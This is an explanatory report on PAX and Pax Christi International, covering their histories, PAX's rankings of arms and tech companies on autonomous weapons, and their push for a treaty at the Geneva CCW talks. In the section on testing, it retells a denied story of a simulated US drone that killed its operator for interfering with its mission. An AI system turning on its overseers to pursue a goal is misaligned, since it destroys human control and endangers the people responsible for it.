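# PAX and Pax Christi International in the autonomous weapons debate

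## PAX, Pax Christi International and the weapons they oppose

PAX is a peace organisation based in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. Pax Christi International is the worldwide Catholic peace movement, with its secretariat in Brussels. The two share an origin and part of their names, and people often confuse them. Both belong to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that has campaigned since April 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. PAX helped found the coalition and studies the companies behind such weapons. Pax Christi International is an ordinary member with closer ties to the Church and a much smaller staff. Neither organisation speaks for the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which takes part in the treaty talks in the same way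 as a state.

### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

*Killer Robots*, PAX's introduction to the subject, defines an autonomous weapon as one that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor data, without a direct human command for that attack. A person still switches the weapon on, but for a period afterwards it can strike without anyone's approval, so the user does not know exactly where or when a strike will happen.

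PAX's main example is the Kargu, a small armed drone used in the war in Libya. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and dives onto a target. UN investigators reported that its users had programmed such weapons to attack without needing a data link to the operator, but this does not show that a Kargu picked out and killed a particular person by itself. PAX also points to the war in Ukraine, where loitering munitions have become steadily more autonomous.

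A definition based on sensors also covers the defensive guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, and hardly anyone wants to outlaw those. PAX therefore asks for a treaty that prohibits fully autonomous weapons and sets rules for the use of all the others. It keeps the phrase "killer robots" for weapons that escape meaningful human control. The coalition's original demand was blunter. *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called for a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

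PAX uses "meaningful human control" as its test but does not formally define the phrase in its introduction. The campaign uses it to mean that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force. The launch statement had already given the reasons for requiring this much. The campaigners thought machines lacked the grasp of context needed to tell a soldier from a civilian or judge whether an attack is proportionate, and a user who does not know where the weapon will strike cannot supply it. They also held that leaving a decision about someone's life to a machine is wrong, however well the machine performs. And if a weapon kills the wrong people, it is unclear whether the commander, the programmer or one of the manufacturers should answer for it.

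The word "meaningful" excludes control that is only formal. Armies also use decision-support systems, software that proposes targets but formally leaves the decision to a human. These systems are not autonomous weapons under PAX's definition, but an officer who approves each proposal within seconds may understand no more about the attack than the user of a Kargu does.

PAX also has security concerns. It expects unregulated autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start, set off an arms race, spread to many kinds of armed group and cause unintended escalation. Better engineering alone would not resolve these concerns, which would remain even if the weapons never mistook a civilian for a soldier. Several military powers, including Israel, Russia and the United States, have responded to the call for a ban by saying that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

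### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the diplomacy happens in Geneva, under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States attach separate protocols to the convention, each dealing with one kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, which gave campaigners a good precedent. Rules on autonomous weapons could also take the form of a protocol.

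According to Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017), states agreed within six months of the campaign's launch to begin talks. They first met in May 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the talks. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any state that is party to the convention may send one. It discusses and drafts possible rules, but only the parties, at their own meetings and review conferences, can decide to negotiate a treaty.

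States in the CCW decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of them can block a decision. PAX blames this rule for the lack of results, arguing that most states want new law and a small minority has obstructed them. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and in the CCW its objection alone would have been enough to block the resolution. However, General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and defenders of consensus usually argue that rules made without the main military powers would leave out the states most likely to build the weapons.

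NGOs attend the CCW as observers. They can address the meeting, circulate papers and talk to delegates informally, but they cannot take part in decisions or block them. The campaign brought 40 experts from 12 countries to the May 2014 meeting and held side events every day, according to its statement in Scoop's *Time for international action on killer robots*. The Holy See, by contrast, is a party to the convention and has the same standing as France or Brazil.

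### From Pax Christi to PAX

Pax Christi began in wartime France as a campaign of prayer for Germany. At the end of 1944 Marthe Dortel-Claudot, a lecturer who had joined the French Resistance, started a small group to pray for German priests and people. Pierre-Marie Théas, the bishop of Montauban in southern France, whom the Gestapo had arrested during the occupation, supported her. Pax Christi International's *Our History* dates the foundation to 13 March 1945, in a flat in Montauban, almost two months before the war in Europe ended. The founders called the campaign a crusade of prayer, and in November 1946 they widened it from Germany to all nations. In 1952, under Pope Pius XII, it gained official status as an international Catholic peace movement.

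Catholics in the Netherlands founded a Dutch branch of Pax Christi in Utrecht on 5 May 1948. PAX was formed from this branch and the Interchurch Peace Council (Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad, IKV), which nine denominations set up in 1966 to study questions of war and peace. The Dutch bishops asked Pax Christi to represent the Catholic Church in the council. After some church mergers, the council now has seven members. PAX's *Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (IKV)* lists the Roman Catholic Church and the Protestant Church in the Netherlands alongside much smaller bodies such as the Remonstrants, the Old Catholics and the Quakers.

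During the 1990s the Dutch Pax Christi changed from an association of volunteers into one whose professional staff ran projects in conflict zones. According to PAX, the Dutch Pax Christi put its programmes, staff and money into a joint organisation with IKV in 2006, though the accounts of the Dutch Pax Christi give the year as 2007. The joint organisation was called IKV Pax Christi until 2014, when it shortened its name to PAX.

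In *De band van PAX met onze Kerk* ("PAX's bond with our Church", 2023), an article in *Op Tocht*, the magazine of the archdiocese of Utrecht, Hans Oldenhof recalls that bishops, and some parishes, saw the name change as part of a drift away from the churches. Parishes were no longer required to take a collection for PAX. PAX replied to such criticism that the new name did not mean abandoning its Christian roots and that it had always kept its independence in its dialogue with the churches. Mijnke Bosman, a member of the IKV board, added that a peace movement seeking new supporters had to show it was open to people of other convictions.

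### Who governs PAX, and how Catholic it is

PAX describes the IKV board and the Pax Christi member council as monitors of its mission, which rests on human dignity and on solidarity with peace activists and victims of war. This role used to carry considerable power. As late as 2023, Oldenhof wrote that PAX's two parent organisations, IKV and Pax Christi, appointed the members of its supervisory board. The T.M.C. Asser Instituut's *Academic director and member of the board Janne Nijman joins the PAX* (2019), for example, reports that Pax Christi's council had chosen one new supervisor and IKV's board another.

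PAX changed its statutes in June 2024 to increase its administrative distance from IKV and Pax Christi, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026). Under the new statutes (PAX, 2024), the supervisory board fills five of its six seats itself. IKV and Pax Christi jointly appoint the sixth member, who may not chair the board. The board appoints and dismisses the director and approves the budget. Besides their one seat, the two parent organizations keep only a written agreement on peace work in the Netherlands, which generally runs for four years.

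Pax Christi Nederland still exists alongside PAX as a small association with its own board and members. Its *Financial Statements 2025* (2026) record 1,266 contributing members, who brought in about €48,000. Under a standing agreement, any surplus goes to PAX.

"Catholic" describes only half of PAX's origins, and "ecumenical in origin" would be more accurate. Its statutes name the traditions of IKV and Pax Christi, and the biblical call to peace and justice that guides them, as a source of inspiration. But they define PAX's purpose as protecting civilians, human rights and the international legal order, with no mention of religion. Oldenhof counted about 120 employees, few of them with a church background, and reported that a recent director had regarded the churches as external relations. PAX sets its salaries by the scales of the Protestant Church. The Catholic bishops' conference appoints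 a member of the IKV board, which has a say in one of PAX's six supervisory seats, but no bishop can tell PAX what to say about weapons.

PAX also calls itself independent of political interests, but the Dutch foreign ministry was its largest institutional funder in 2024. Its income that year was €17.8 million, of which its 9,910 paying supporters gave €928,811, roughly 5%. Oldenhof concluded from this kind of dependence on government money that PAX does what the government considers important but cannot do itself through its embassies.

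The strong form of that charge is hard to square with a 2024 court ruling against the Dutch state, PAX's main funder, in a case PAX itself helped bring. PAX, Oxfam Novib and The Rights Forum had sued over the export of F-35 fighter parts to Israel, and in February the court of appeal in The Hague ordered the exports to stop. (The supreme court later held that the assessment was for the minister to make.) PAX is still vulnerable when grants end. It expected to have less than half its former resources from January 2026, as large subsidies ran out, including the ministry's.

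### How Pax Christi International works

Pax Christi International is a federation of national sections and other organisations, which run their own affairs and meet in a general assembly. Pax Christi International's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the number of member organisations at over 100. PAX, using a different method, counts more than thirty national sections and related organisations, with over 60,000 individual members. PAX is connected to the worldwide movement through the Dutch section, a small association called Pax Christi Nederland.

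Cardinal Maurice Feltin, the archbishop of Paris, was Pax Christi International's first president, and until 2007 every president was a bishop or cardinal. Since then a bishop and a woman have shared the office. The members elect both co-presidents at their general meeting, as Pax Christi International (2022) reported of an earlier pair, so Rome does not appoint them. Pax Christi International's *Meet the Team* lists the current co-presidents as Sister Teresia Wamuyu Wachira, who teaches peace studies in Nairobi, and Bishop Jose Colin Bagaforo of Kidapawan in the Philippines. They sit on an international board of sixteen, where Bagaforo is the only bishop. Most of the others are lay people, including a former defence minister of the Central African Republic.

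Martha Inés Romero, the secretary general of Pax Christi International, heads a staff of ten, including one advocacy officer. Two representatives follow the UN in Geneva. With so few people, the movement has to choose what to work on, and autonomous weapons are not near the top of its list. Disarmament is one of its four advocacy priorities up to 2030, but most of its disarmament work in 2025 concerned nuclear weapons, with delegates in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and at the nuclear treaty meetings. It lists the CCW among the agreements it supports. PAX, by contrast, has a project leader for autonomous weapons.

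### Their places in Stop Killer Robots

The campaign's own lists do not support the claim in some encyclopedia entries that Pax Christi International was on its steering committee, the body that led it. Representatives of seven NGOs established the campaign in New York in October 2012, and by the launch in London the following April the committee had nine members. One was "IKV Pax Christi (The Netherlands)", which the campaign counted among its national organisations. IKV Pax Christi had published a report on drones and robots in war as early as 2011. In May 2014 the campaign listed it as "PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi".

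The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) shows that the committee had grown to eleven members, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator and Amnesty International among the newcomers. It lists PAX but not Pax Christi International. PAX's old Dutch name very probably caused the mistake, since a reader who knows only the worldwide movement will assume that "Pax Christi" in a 2013 document means the international organisation in Brussels.

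Pax Christi International is a member of Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries. Pax Christi International seems to give its membership little emphasis, as the list of networks in its 2025 annual report includes the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons but not Stop Killer Robots. Local groups can also join the campaign in their own right, as Pax Christi Northern California has done.

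## How PAX investigates companies that build weapons and military AI

PAX researches companies mostly by reading their websites, the military trade press and published contracts, and in 2019 it also wrote to companies with questions. That year it was working on "Reprogramming War", a series of four reports on groups that could help develop autonomous weapons: states, technology companies, arms producers, and universities and research institutes. For *Don't be evil?*, the technology report of August 2019, PAX surveyed 50 companies and ranked seven of them as "best practice". *Slippery Slope* (Frank Slijper, November 2019) ranked 50 arms producers in a similar way.

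### Fifty arms producers and two questions

PAX began with two lists of the world's hundred largest arms producers, one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and one by the trade publication Defense News. It selected all twelve companies that ranked in the top 20 of both lists. It then added lower-ranked companies active in unmanned and increasingly autonomous weapons, and about a dozen smaller firms with relevant niche products. Because PAX chose most of the 50 companies for their work in this area, the results cannot be generalized to the arms industry as a whole.

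PAX asked each company two questions. The first was whether the company was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them, with "yes", "no" and "prefer not to answer" as the possible replies. The second was whether it had a position or policy to keep its work from contributing to such weapons, and if not, why not.

The questionnaire described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets "without meaningful human control", but it did not explain what counted as meaningful. A company could therefore honestly deny working on such weapons while building one that PAX would consider to lack meaningful human control. Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions. None of the eight said it was working on lethal autonomous weapons.

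Slijper combined the replies with public information and used three criteria to place each company in one of three ranks: whether it develops technologies relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it works on increasingly autonomous weapons, and whether it has committed to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons.

| Rank | Companies | What the key requires |
|---|---|---|
| High concern | 30 | The company works on relevant technologies and did not respond to the survey in a meaningful way. |
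| Medium concern | 16 | The company works on relevant technologies and explained how it ensures human control, or PAX knows of no such work and the company did not respond. |
| Best practice | 4 | The company explained how it ensures human control. |

The four "best practice" companies were Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia, QinetiQ of the United Kingdom and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo. Among the 30 companies of high concern, Slijper singled out ten: Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon in the United States; AVIC and CASC in China; Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), Elbit and Rafael in Israel; Rostec in Russia; and STM in Turkey.

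### The Kargu and the Mini Harpy

Loitering munitions worried PAX most. Slijper considered them one step away from operating without meaningful human control. Only a handful of countries, above all Israel, had made them a decade earlier, but by 2019 he could also list products from Turkey, China, Taiwan, Poland, Russia, Australia and the United States.

The Kargu, a drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, weighs less than 7 kilograms, has a range of 15 kilometres and can fly for half an hour. STM had delivered about 150 to the Turkish armed forces, and its general manager said up to 30 could attack together as a swarm. A company video advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates". New Scientist concluded from such material that Turkey would be the first country to use drones that find, track and kill people without human intervention.

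STM's own phrase supports a weaker claim, because a soldier who types in coordinates has at least decided where the weapon will strike. But STM was also adding facial recognition, which matters more for human control because a drone that can tell faces apart could in principle choose its victim from among the people it finds.

IAI's Mini Harpy combines features of two older weapons: the Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, and the Harop, which keeps a human in the loop. It can circle for two hours and has a range of 100 kilometres. IAI says that the operator keeps control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. It also says that the weapon waits in the air for a target to appear and then destroys it "within seconds". Both statements can be true, but an operator with only seconds to stop an attack may not have time to identify the target.

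The older Harpy also shows how such weapons spread. China bought it from Israel in the 1990s, which angered the United States, and in 2017 the Chinese company AVIC displayed a weapon that closely resembles it.

### Lockheed Martin and QinetiQ under the three criteria

Lockheed Martin easily meets the two criteria about technology. In an experiment called Have Raider, it used an F-16 to stand in for an unmanned aircraft, and the F-16 autonomously planned and carried out strikes on ground targets. One of the company's managers described "dialable autonomy", in which the operator chooses how much to leave to the machine. At the highest setting he described, the aircraft works out how to complete the mission and then requests clearance.

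The company also makes the LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile that can locate its target where communications are jammed. Lockheed Martin described the missile as "autonomous" until 2014. The Pentagon called it semi-autonomous, but when The New York Times asked that year how it selects targets, the company and the Pentagon's research agency said that was classified. On the remaining criterion, commitment, Slijper found no clear policy on human control at Lockheed Martin, which did not answer the survey. PAX ranked the company as high concern.

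QinetiQ also works on relevant technologies. It makes armed ground robots and helped to develop Taranis, an experimental British combat drone designed to identify targets within a chosen area and send the data to a human operator for approval. Unlike Lockheed Martin, it sent PAX a policy, written by its ethics committee and approved by its main board. The policy forbids QinetiQ to develop anything "capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". QinetiQ added that, for armed ground robots, only trained military personnel may make decisions on acquiring targets and firing. PAX ranked the company as best practice.

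The two companies therefore differ in their policy. They were even involved with the same machine. In September 2019, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon test-fired anti-tank missiles from a modified version of THeMIS, a tracked robot vehicle made by Milrem. QinetiQ's American subsidiary had helped to develop the modified version. PAX gave Milrem and QinetiQ its best rank, and Lockheed Martin and Raytheon its worst. Milrem had told PAX that it always chooses partners who share its values, which is hard to reconcile with PAX's opinion of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

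### What a rank measures

Companies had to reply to be ranked "best practice", so the ranks partly measure willingness to answer a letter from a peace organisation. Northrop Grumman was the only American company to respond, while European companies responded much more often. This may reflect a difference in attitude, but European companies may also have been more used to questions from European campaigners.

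The Chinese results are weaker still. Slijper reports in a note that the website of CASC, a state aerospace company, had no contact form and that messages to its only public email address bounced. PAX still ranked CASC among the companies of high concern, a category it defines partly by the lack of a meaningful response. PAX had good reason to be concerned about the loitering munitions CASC makes, but the company's silence is not evidence of its policy if it never received the questions.

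PAX's "medium concern" rank groups together companies with little in common. Eight companies answered PAX's questions, and PAX ranked four of them best practice, so at most four could have received the "medium concern" rank by explaining how they keep control. By PAX's definitions, the other twelve or more in that rank must be companies that did not respond and that PAX did not know to be working on relevant weapons technologies. A reader who sees "medium concern" beside a name cannot tell whether PAX found the company's policy insufficient or knows little about the company.

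The definitions also overlap. A company that works on relevant technologies and explains how it ensures human control, as QinetiQ does, meets the requirements for both "medium concern" and "best practice". The summary of *Slippery Slope* sets a stricter test for "best practice", requiring a "clearly framed position or policy" for keeping a human in the loop. This helps, but PAX must still judge which positions are clear enough.

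That judgement was generous to Leonardo. The company told PAX that autonomous systems in safety-critical contexts must be subject to "supervision and human control", but it accepted arrangements in which a human only supervises the system and can step in. Leonardo is also one of three owners of the missile maker MBDA, whose British arm produces the Dual-Mode Brimstone. Soldiers can send this missile to search an area for a type of target, and SIPRI described it as the only guided munition in service that selects its own targets. Slijper mentions the connection and concedes that some "best practice" companies may still make weapons with a degree of autonomy.

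He also declined to draw conclusions about how autonomous any product is, because companies do not publish all the technical details. Their published descriptions can also overstate or understate a product's autonomy. For years arms producers used "autonomous" as a selling point, and Northrop Grumman seemed to apply the word to everything unmanned. After the public debate began, many companies rewrote their product descriptions to mention a human in the loop, but these edits may not reflect any change in the weapons themselves.

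For these reasons the ranking is a poor guide to which company's weapons are most dangerous. It is more useful as a record of which companies would put a limit on their own work in writing, and in what words. For example, BAE Systems, the largest British arms producer, told the German organisation Facing Finance in 2018 that there should always be a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. A year later it told PAX that it supported its customers' view that there needs to be "human input over the use of force". Slijper pointed out that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control". BAE had also moved from stating its own view to supporting that of its customers.

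Thales of France was also less explicit in its reply to PAX than in public. Its chief executive had told journalists in January 2019 that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots", but the reply described a general programme for transparent and ethical AI, with a charter still in preparation. Elbit referred PAX to its published information, and IAI declined to take part.

The survey replies are not evidence that PAX changed any company's policy. QinetiQ described a rule it already had, and Arquus called its policy "constant". Industry support for a ban did not depend on the survey either, since the BDI, the main association of German industry, had called for a binding ban in early 2019.

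### What PAX asks of companies

PAX wants arms producers to declare publicly that they will not contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, and to adopt a policy that puts this into practice. Under that policy, an ethics committee would assess every new project, and engineers would design weapons to keep meaningful human control. PAX also asks companies to tell employees what they are working on and let them discuss their concerns openly.

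PAX's most demanding proposal is that companies add a contract clause forbidding the use of their technology in lethal autonomous weapons, especially in agreements with defence ministries and other arms producers. This would address cases like the THeMIS vehicle. Milrem told PAX that it was developing autonomy only for driving, but other companies mount the weapons, and a promise by Milrem alone does not bind them. However, a defence ministry would have little reason to accept such a clause unless its government already supported the limit, and a supplier that insisted on one could lose the order to a competitor.

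Slijper expected this kind of pressure and warned that without a ban by states, an arms race would probably push less responsible companies to remove the human from the decision. He saw company policies as a way to strengthen the norm while states negotiated. He addressed his recommendations to the companies, not to their banks or shareholders.

### "When algorithms go to war"

In 2019 PAX covered technology companies and arms producers in separate reports, but by June 2026 it no longer considered the division useful. PAX wrote *When algorithms go to war* with Privacy International, a London-based organisation that campaigns against surveillance. The report describes the two sectors as fusing into a new military-industrial complex. Its 17 main company profiles draw on military contracts and the companies' published policies.

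Four of the companies make computing hardware: AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX supply cloud services, software and generative AI. Anduril and Palantir are "neo-primes", younger venture-backed firms that compete with the armed forces' traditional main contractors. The remaining five are the world's largest arms producers: BAE Systems, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX (formerly Raytheon).

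Contracts are better evidence than survey replies in that they exist whether or not a company wants to talk to PAX. They show who supplies an army, and often for how much money, but less about how the army uses what it buys. A contract for cloud storage, for instance, may not show whether the army keeps its payroll or its target lists there. Contracts also provide more evidence about countries that publish them, and in 2019 PAX had already found much more public information about Western companies than about Chinese ones.

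All but one of the 17 selected companies have their headquarters in the United States. The exception, BAE Systems, gets much of its revenue from American military contracts. PAX and Privacy International say they weighted the selection towards the biggest companies, and they also look briefly at China as the only other state with comparable capacity.

The choice makes sense for a study of concentrated power, but it leaves out most of the companies that had worried PAX before. Of the ten that Slijper singled out as high concern, only Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, since renamed, have a main profile in 2026. STM, which makes the Kargu, and IAI, which makes the Mini Harpy, have none. Yet one of the study's main findings is that increasingly autonomous weapons are spreading and that armies are testing them in battle, and smaller producers of cheap loitering munitions play a large part in this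 trend.

#### Abandoned limits

Another headline finding is that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines", though the accompanying summary more cautiously describes an erosion of their ethical commitments. Alphabet's Google fits the stronger wording. It pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and was one of the seven "best practice" technology companies in *Don't be evil?*, but it removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. This exposes a weakness in the 2019 rankings, which gave the most credit for a written commitment that the company could withdraw at any time.

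The finding is harder to apply to the arms producers. Northrop Grumman told PAX in 2019 that it was not developing weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, but that it had no specific policy on the area, so it had none to abandon. BAE Systems had a position, but had already softened the wording by then. In 2026 PAX and Privacy International placed both companies among the traditional producers that "race to build increasingly autonomous weapons". This does not contradict what the two companies wrote in 2019, because they denied making weapons without meaningful human control, and a weapon can become much more autonomous before its manufacturer admits that it lacks such control.

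#### Decision-support systems

The 2019 survey's questions covered only weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. A company that sold decision-support systems, which formally leave the decision to a human, could therefore easily answer "no". This gap became more important as armies adopted AI for choosing targets.

These systems are central to the 2026 study. PAX and Privacy International argue that they compress the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and so weaken human control. A company can contribute to such systems without making weapons, which is why the study includes chip makers and cloud providers alongside Lockheed Martin.

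The headline finding is that decision-support systems make meaningful human control impossible, but according to the summary, they weaken it. The difference matters for regulation because if the systems only weaken control, a law could require armies to slow down, check the evidence for each target and record who approved it, whereas if they make control impossible, only a prohibition would be enough. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since an army can use the same software to propose ten or a thousand targets a day.

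Privacy International's influence is clearest in the findings on surveillance. The two organisations argue that the technologies used to find targets in war also serve mass state surveillance, and that civilian digital infrastructure has become both a weapon and a target. For example, a data centre that holds both hospital records and military data may attract an attack that endangers the hospital's patients.

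In 2019 PAX asked each arms producer to adopt a policy on one kind of weapon and asked states to ban it. PAX and Privacy International now call on both states and companies for binding international rules on AI across the military domain, based on humanitarian and human rights law, and for corporate accountability.

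## How the two organisations press governments for a treaty

PAX wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. States could keep other autonomous weapons under rules that leave a person in control. Stop Killer Robots makes the same demand, which Pax Christi International endorsed in a 2023 interfaith appeal. PAX argues for the treaty mainly through reports and statements at the Geneva talks, while Pax Christi International works mainly through religious networks. By November 2026 most CCW states wanted negotiations, but Russia and the United States prevented the convention from opening them.

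### What the treaty would require

In *Increasing complexity*, PAX's fullest account of meaningful human control, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) argue that the user of a weapon must be able to predict an attack's effects on the target and its surroundings, and to explain them afterwards. A user who cannot predict the effects cannot judge whether the attack is lawful, and if nobody can explain them, it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

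They derive three conditions from this. The user must understand how the weapon works, especially what might trigger an attack. The user must know the area, including whether civilians are there. The user must also be able to limit how long the weapon operates, how far it ranges and what types of target it attacks. The user does not need an engineer's knowledge. Kayser and Pletsch compare this to driving a car, where the driver must know how the car will respond but need not understand the engine. PAX would ban weapons that make these conditions impossible to meet.

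Kayser and Pletsch justify the ban on weapons that target people by arguing that such weapons violate human dignity, because they match people against a simplified profile and attack them without any person making a moral choice. They add that a person's legal status in war can change from one moment to the next. For example, a soldier who surrenders becomes protected at once, but a sensor may not register the surrender.

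Their third reason is bias. They cite research by Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini in which facial recognition systems misidentified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. Bias is the weakest of the three reasons for a permanent ban because better software could narrow the gap, whereas the argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

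### Target recognition and swarms

Older autonomous weapons meet PAX's conditions fairly easily. The Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, two air defence guns, stay in one position close to their operators and fire at incoming projectiles. The operators know roughly where the guns will shoot and at what, and can switch them off if something changes.

Target recognition software makes the first condition harder to apply. The manufacturer of the Blowfish, a two-metre unmanned helicopter, says the aircraft can identify vehicles, drones and people. A user may know that such a machine looks for vehicles without knowing what else it could mistake for one. If the software relies on deep learning, even its designers may be unable to explain why it classified an object as it did. Kayser and Pletsch mention simpler models that people can interpret and that are sometimes just as accurate, but a treaty would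 still have to specify how much understanding is enough.

Testing doesn't fully solve the problem either, because reliable training data from wars are scarce and software can fail in new conditions. Kayser and Pletsch illustrate this with a story about a simulated American drone that killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The US Air Force denied that the test took place. Kayser and Pletsch reply that it could have happened, but that does not make the story good evidence. A better example of theirs is a self-driving Uber test car that hit a pedestrian because its developers had not allowed for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

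The weapons in a swarm cooperate, so the user has to predict how they will react to each other as well as to possible targets. Limits that make one drone predictable may not be enough for thirty that share information and divide up the targets. A treaty that only limited each weapon separately could therefore leave swarms unpredictable.

It is also hard to tell from a weapon's hardware whether it is autonomous. In early 2023 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, containing an Nvidia processor. The AI scientist Alexander Nedergaard told PAX that an autonomous weapon would need such a processor, but a drone could also use one just to navigate. Most loitering munitions seem to require a human to approve the attack, but according to Kayser and Pletsch, manufacturers could easily remove that step. An inspector who examined only the hardware therefore could not tell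 whether an army was complying with the treaty.

### The call for a moratorium

In 2026 PAX and Privacy International asked states to stop using AI systems for the use of force until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. This moratorium would include decision-support systems, which PAX's proposed treaty would exclude because a human formally makes the decision. They also asked companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime and asked investors to require guarantees from the companies they finance.

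Kayser and Pletsch cite a 2020 exercise as an example of how much AI can speed up targeting. The US Army cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

The moratorium is much harder for governments to accept than the treaty. Armies would have to stop using software they already use in war before anyone had agreed on the rules that would allow its use again. The moratorium also needs a wider forum than the talks on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has set up separate discussions on AI in the military domain, which began with informal exchanges in June 2026.

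### PAX at the Geneva talks

PAX has taken part in the Geneva talks since 2014. As an observer without a vote, it tries to influence the wording of the draft.

The Group of Governmental Experts has had a draft text since 2024. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), states instructed the group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, presented a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session.

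On 3 September 2025 PAX's Roos Boer spoke for Stop Killer Robots about the part of this text on human control. According to PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), she welcomed the attention to predictability and to limits on targets, duration and area, which closely match PAX's own conditions. But she regretted that the latest version no longer contained a general prohibition on systems without such control. She also objected to a new paragraph that merely limited real-time machine learning in choosing and attacking targets. A weapon that keeps learning during a mission may stop behaving as it did when its user was trained on it.

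Boer also asked for a specific ban on systems that target people. The campaign has made little progress on this point. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) acknowledges that states had still not addressed such weapons in the expert group.

The campaign supported the rolling text as a basis for negotiations despite these objections, as did a growing number of governments. Brazil spoke for 42 countries at the September 2025 session, and a year later Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that 76 states favoured moving to negotiations.

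The Dutch foreign ministry helped to fund PAX, so the Dutch chair put the organisation in an unusual position. Boer criticised a text that Dutch diplomats were drafting, which counts against the view that PAX only does what the ministry wants. But a chair has to reflect what other governments will accept, so her criticism was also aimed at the states that had asked for the changes. PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death* quotes Boer at another session under the Dutch chair, where she called for "an international ban on autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control".

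### Pax Christi International and the interfaith appeal

Pax Christi International has mostly argued for a treaty alongside other religious groups. At a meeting in Costa Rica, organisations and individuals of several faiths formed a group to oppose the unregulated development of autonomous weapons. Their appeal reached the CCW in May 2023. The World Council of Churches, which includes hundreds of Protestant and Orthodox churches, published the text, signed by fifteen organisations.

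Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes the fifteen signatories as "Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organizations". They include the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai International, but none has a recognisably Muslim name, and two are the Hungarian and New Zealand branches of the campaign against killer robots. Six are from New Zealand, including the national section of Pax Christi, which signed in its own right.

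The appeal makes the same demands as PAX, but its argument is mainly moral. The signatories believe that every human being has an inalienable dignity, and they condemn "digital dehumanisation", in which a machine treats a person as data to process. They also argue that machines will never be conscious or feel empathy or compassion, so they should not decide who lives or dies. The signatories claim that many AI scientists largely share this view of machines.

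The claim about consciousness is open to dispute, but the appeal does not depend on it. A weapon could treat people as data whether or not it was conscious, and a commander who deployed it would still have left the choice of victim to a machine. The argument from dignity, however, depends on a moral premise that some governments may not share. A critic could reply that if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would, refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths. The signatories' position implies that states should refuse it anyway, at least if it targets people.

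The accountability argument may persuade people who reject that premise. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that a commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. An opponent of a treaty could accept this and conclude that existing rules already identify who is responsible. But a court may find it hard to blame a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon would do. PAX's requirement that users be able to predict and explain an attack is meant to prevent such cases.

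The appeal did not change the outcome of the talks that month. Pax Christi International reported that the expert group had failed to overcome opposition to any binding controls, and blamed Russia for leading the effort to block progress.

### The case against new law

Russia's main argument is that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, the legal news service Jurist reports. An army must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm, whatever weapon it uses. An attack that breaks these rules is illegal even without a new treaty, and on this view there is no reason to ban a weapon that an army can use while following them.

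Some delegations also object to writing human control into a treaty because the concept does not appear in existing law. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether existing law already contains the term.

PAX has made two different arguments for a treaty. Kayser and Pletsch start from existing law, which is addressed to people and requires them to make judgements about each attack. They argue that a treaty would make explicit the human control this law already depends on. Boer told the expert group that a treaty should establish what states find "fundamentally ethically unacceptable", as well as ensure compliance with existing law. Kayser and Pletsch's argument is more likely to persuade a government that accepts humanitarian law but doubts that it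 is wrong in itself for machines to kill people.

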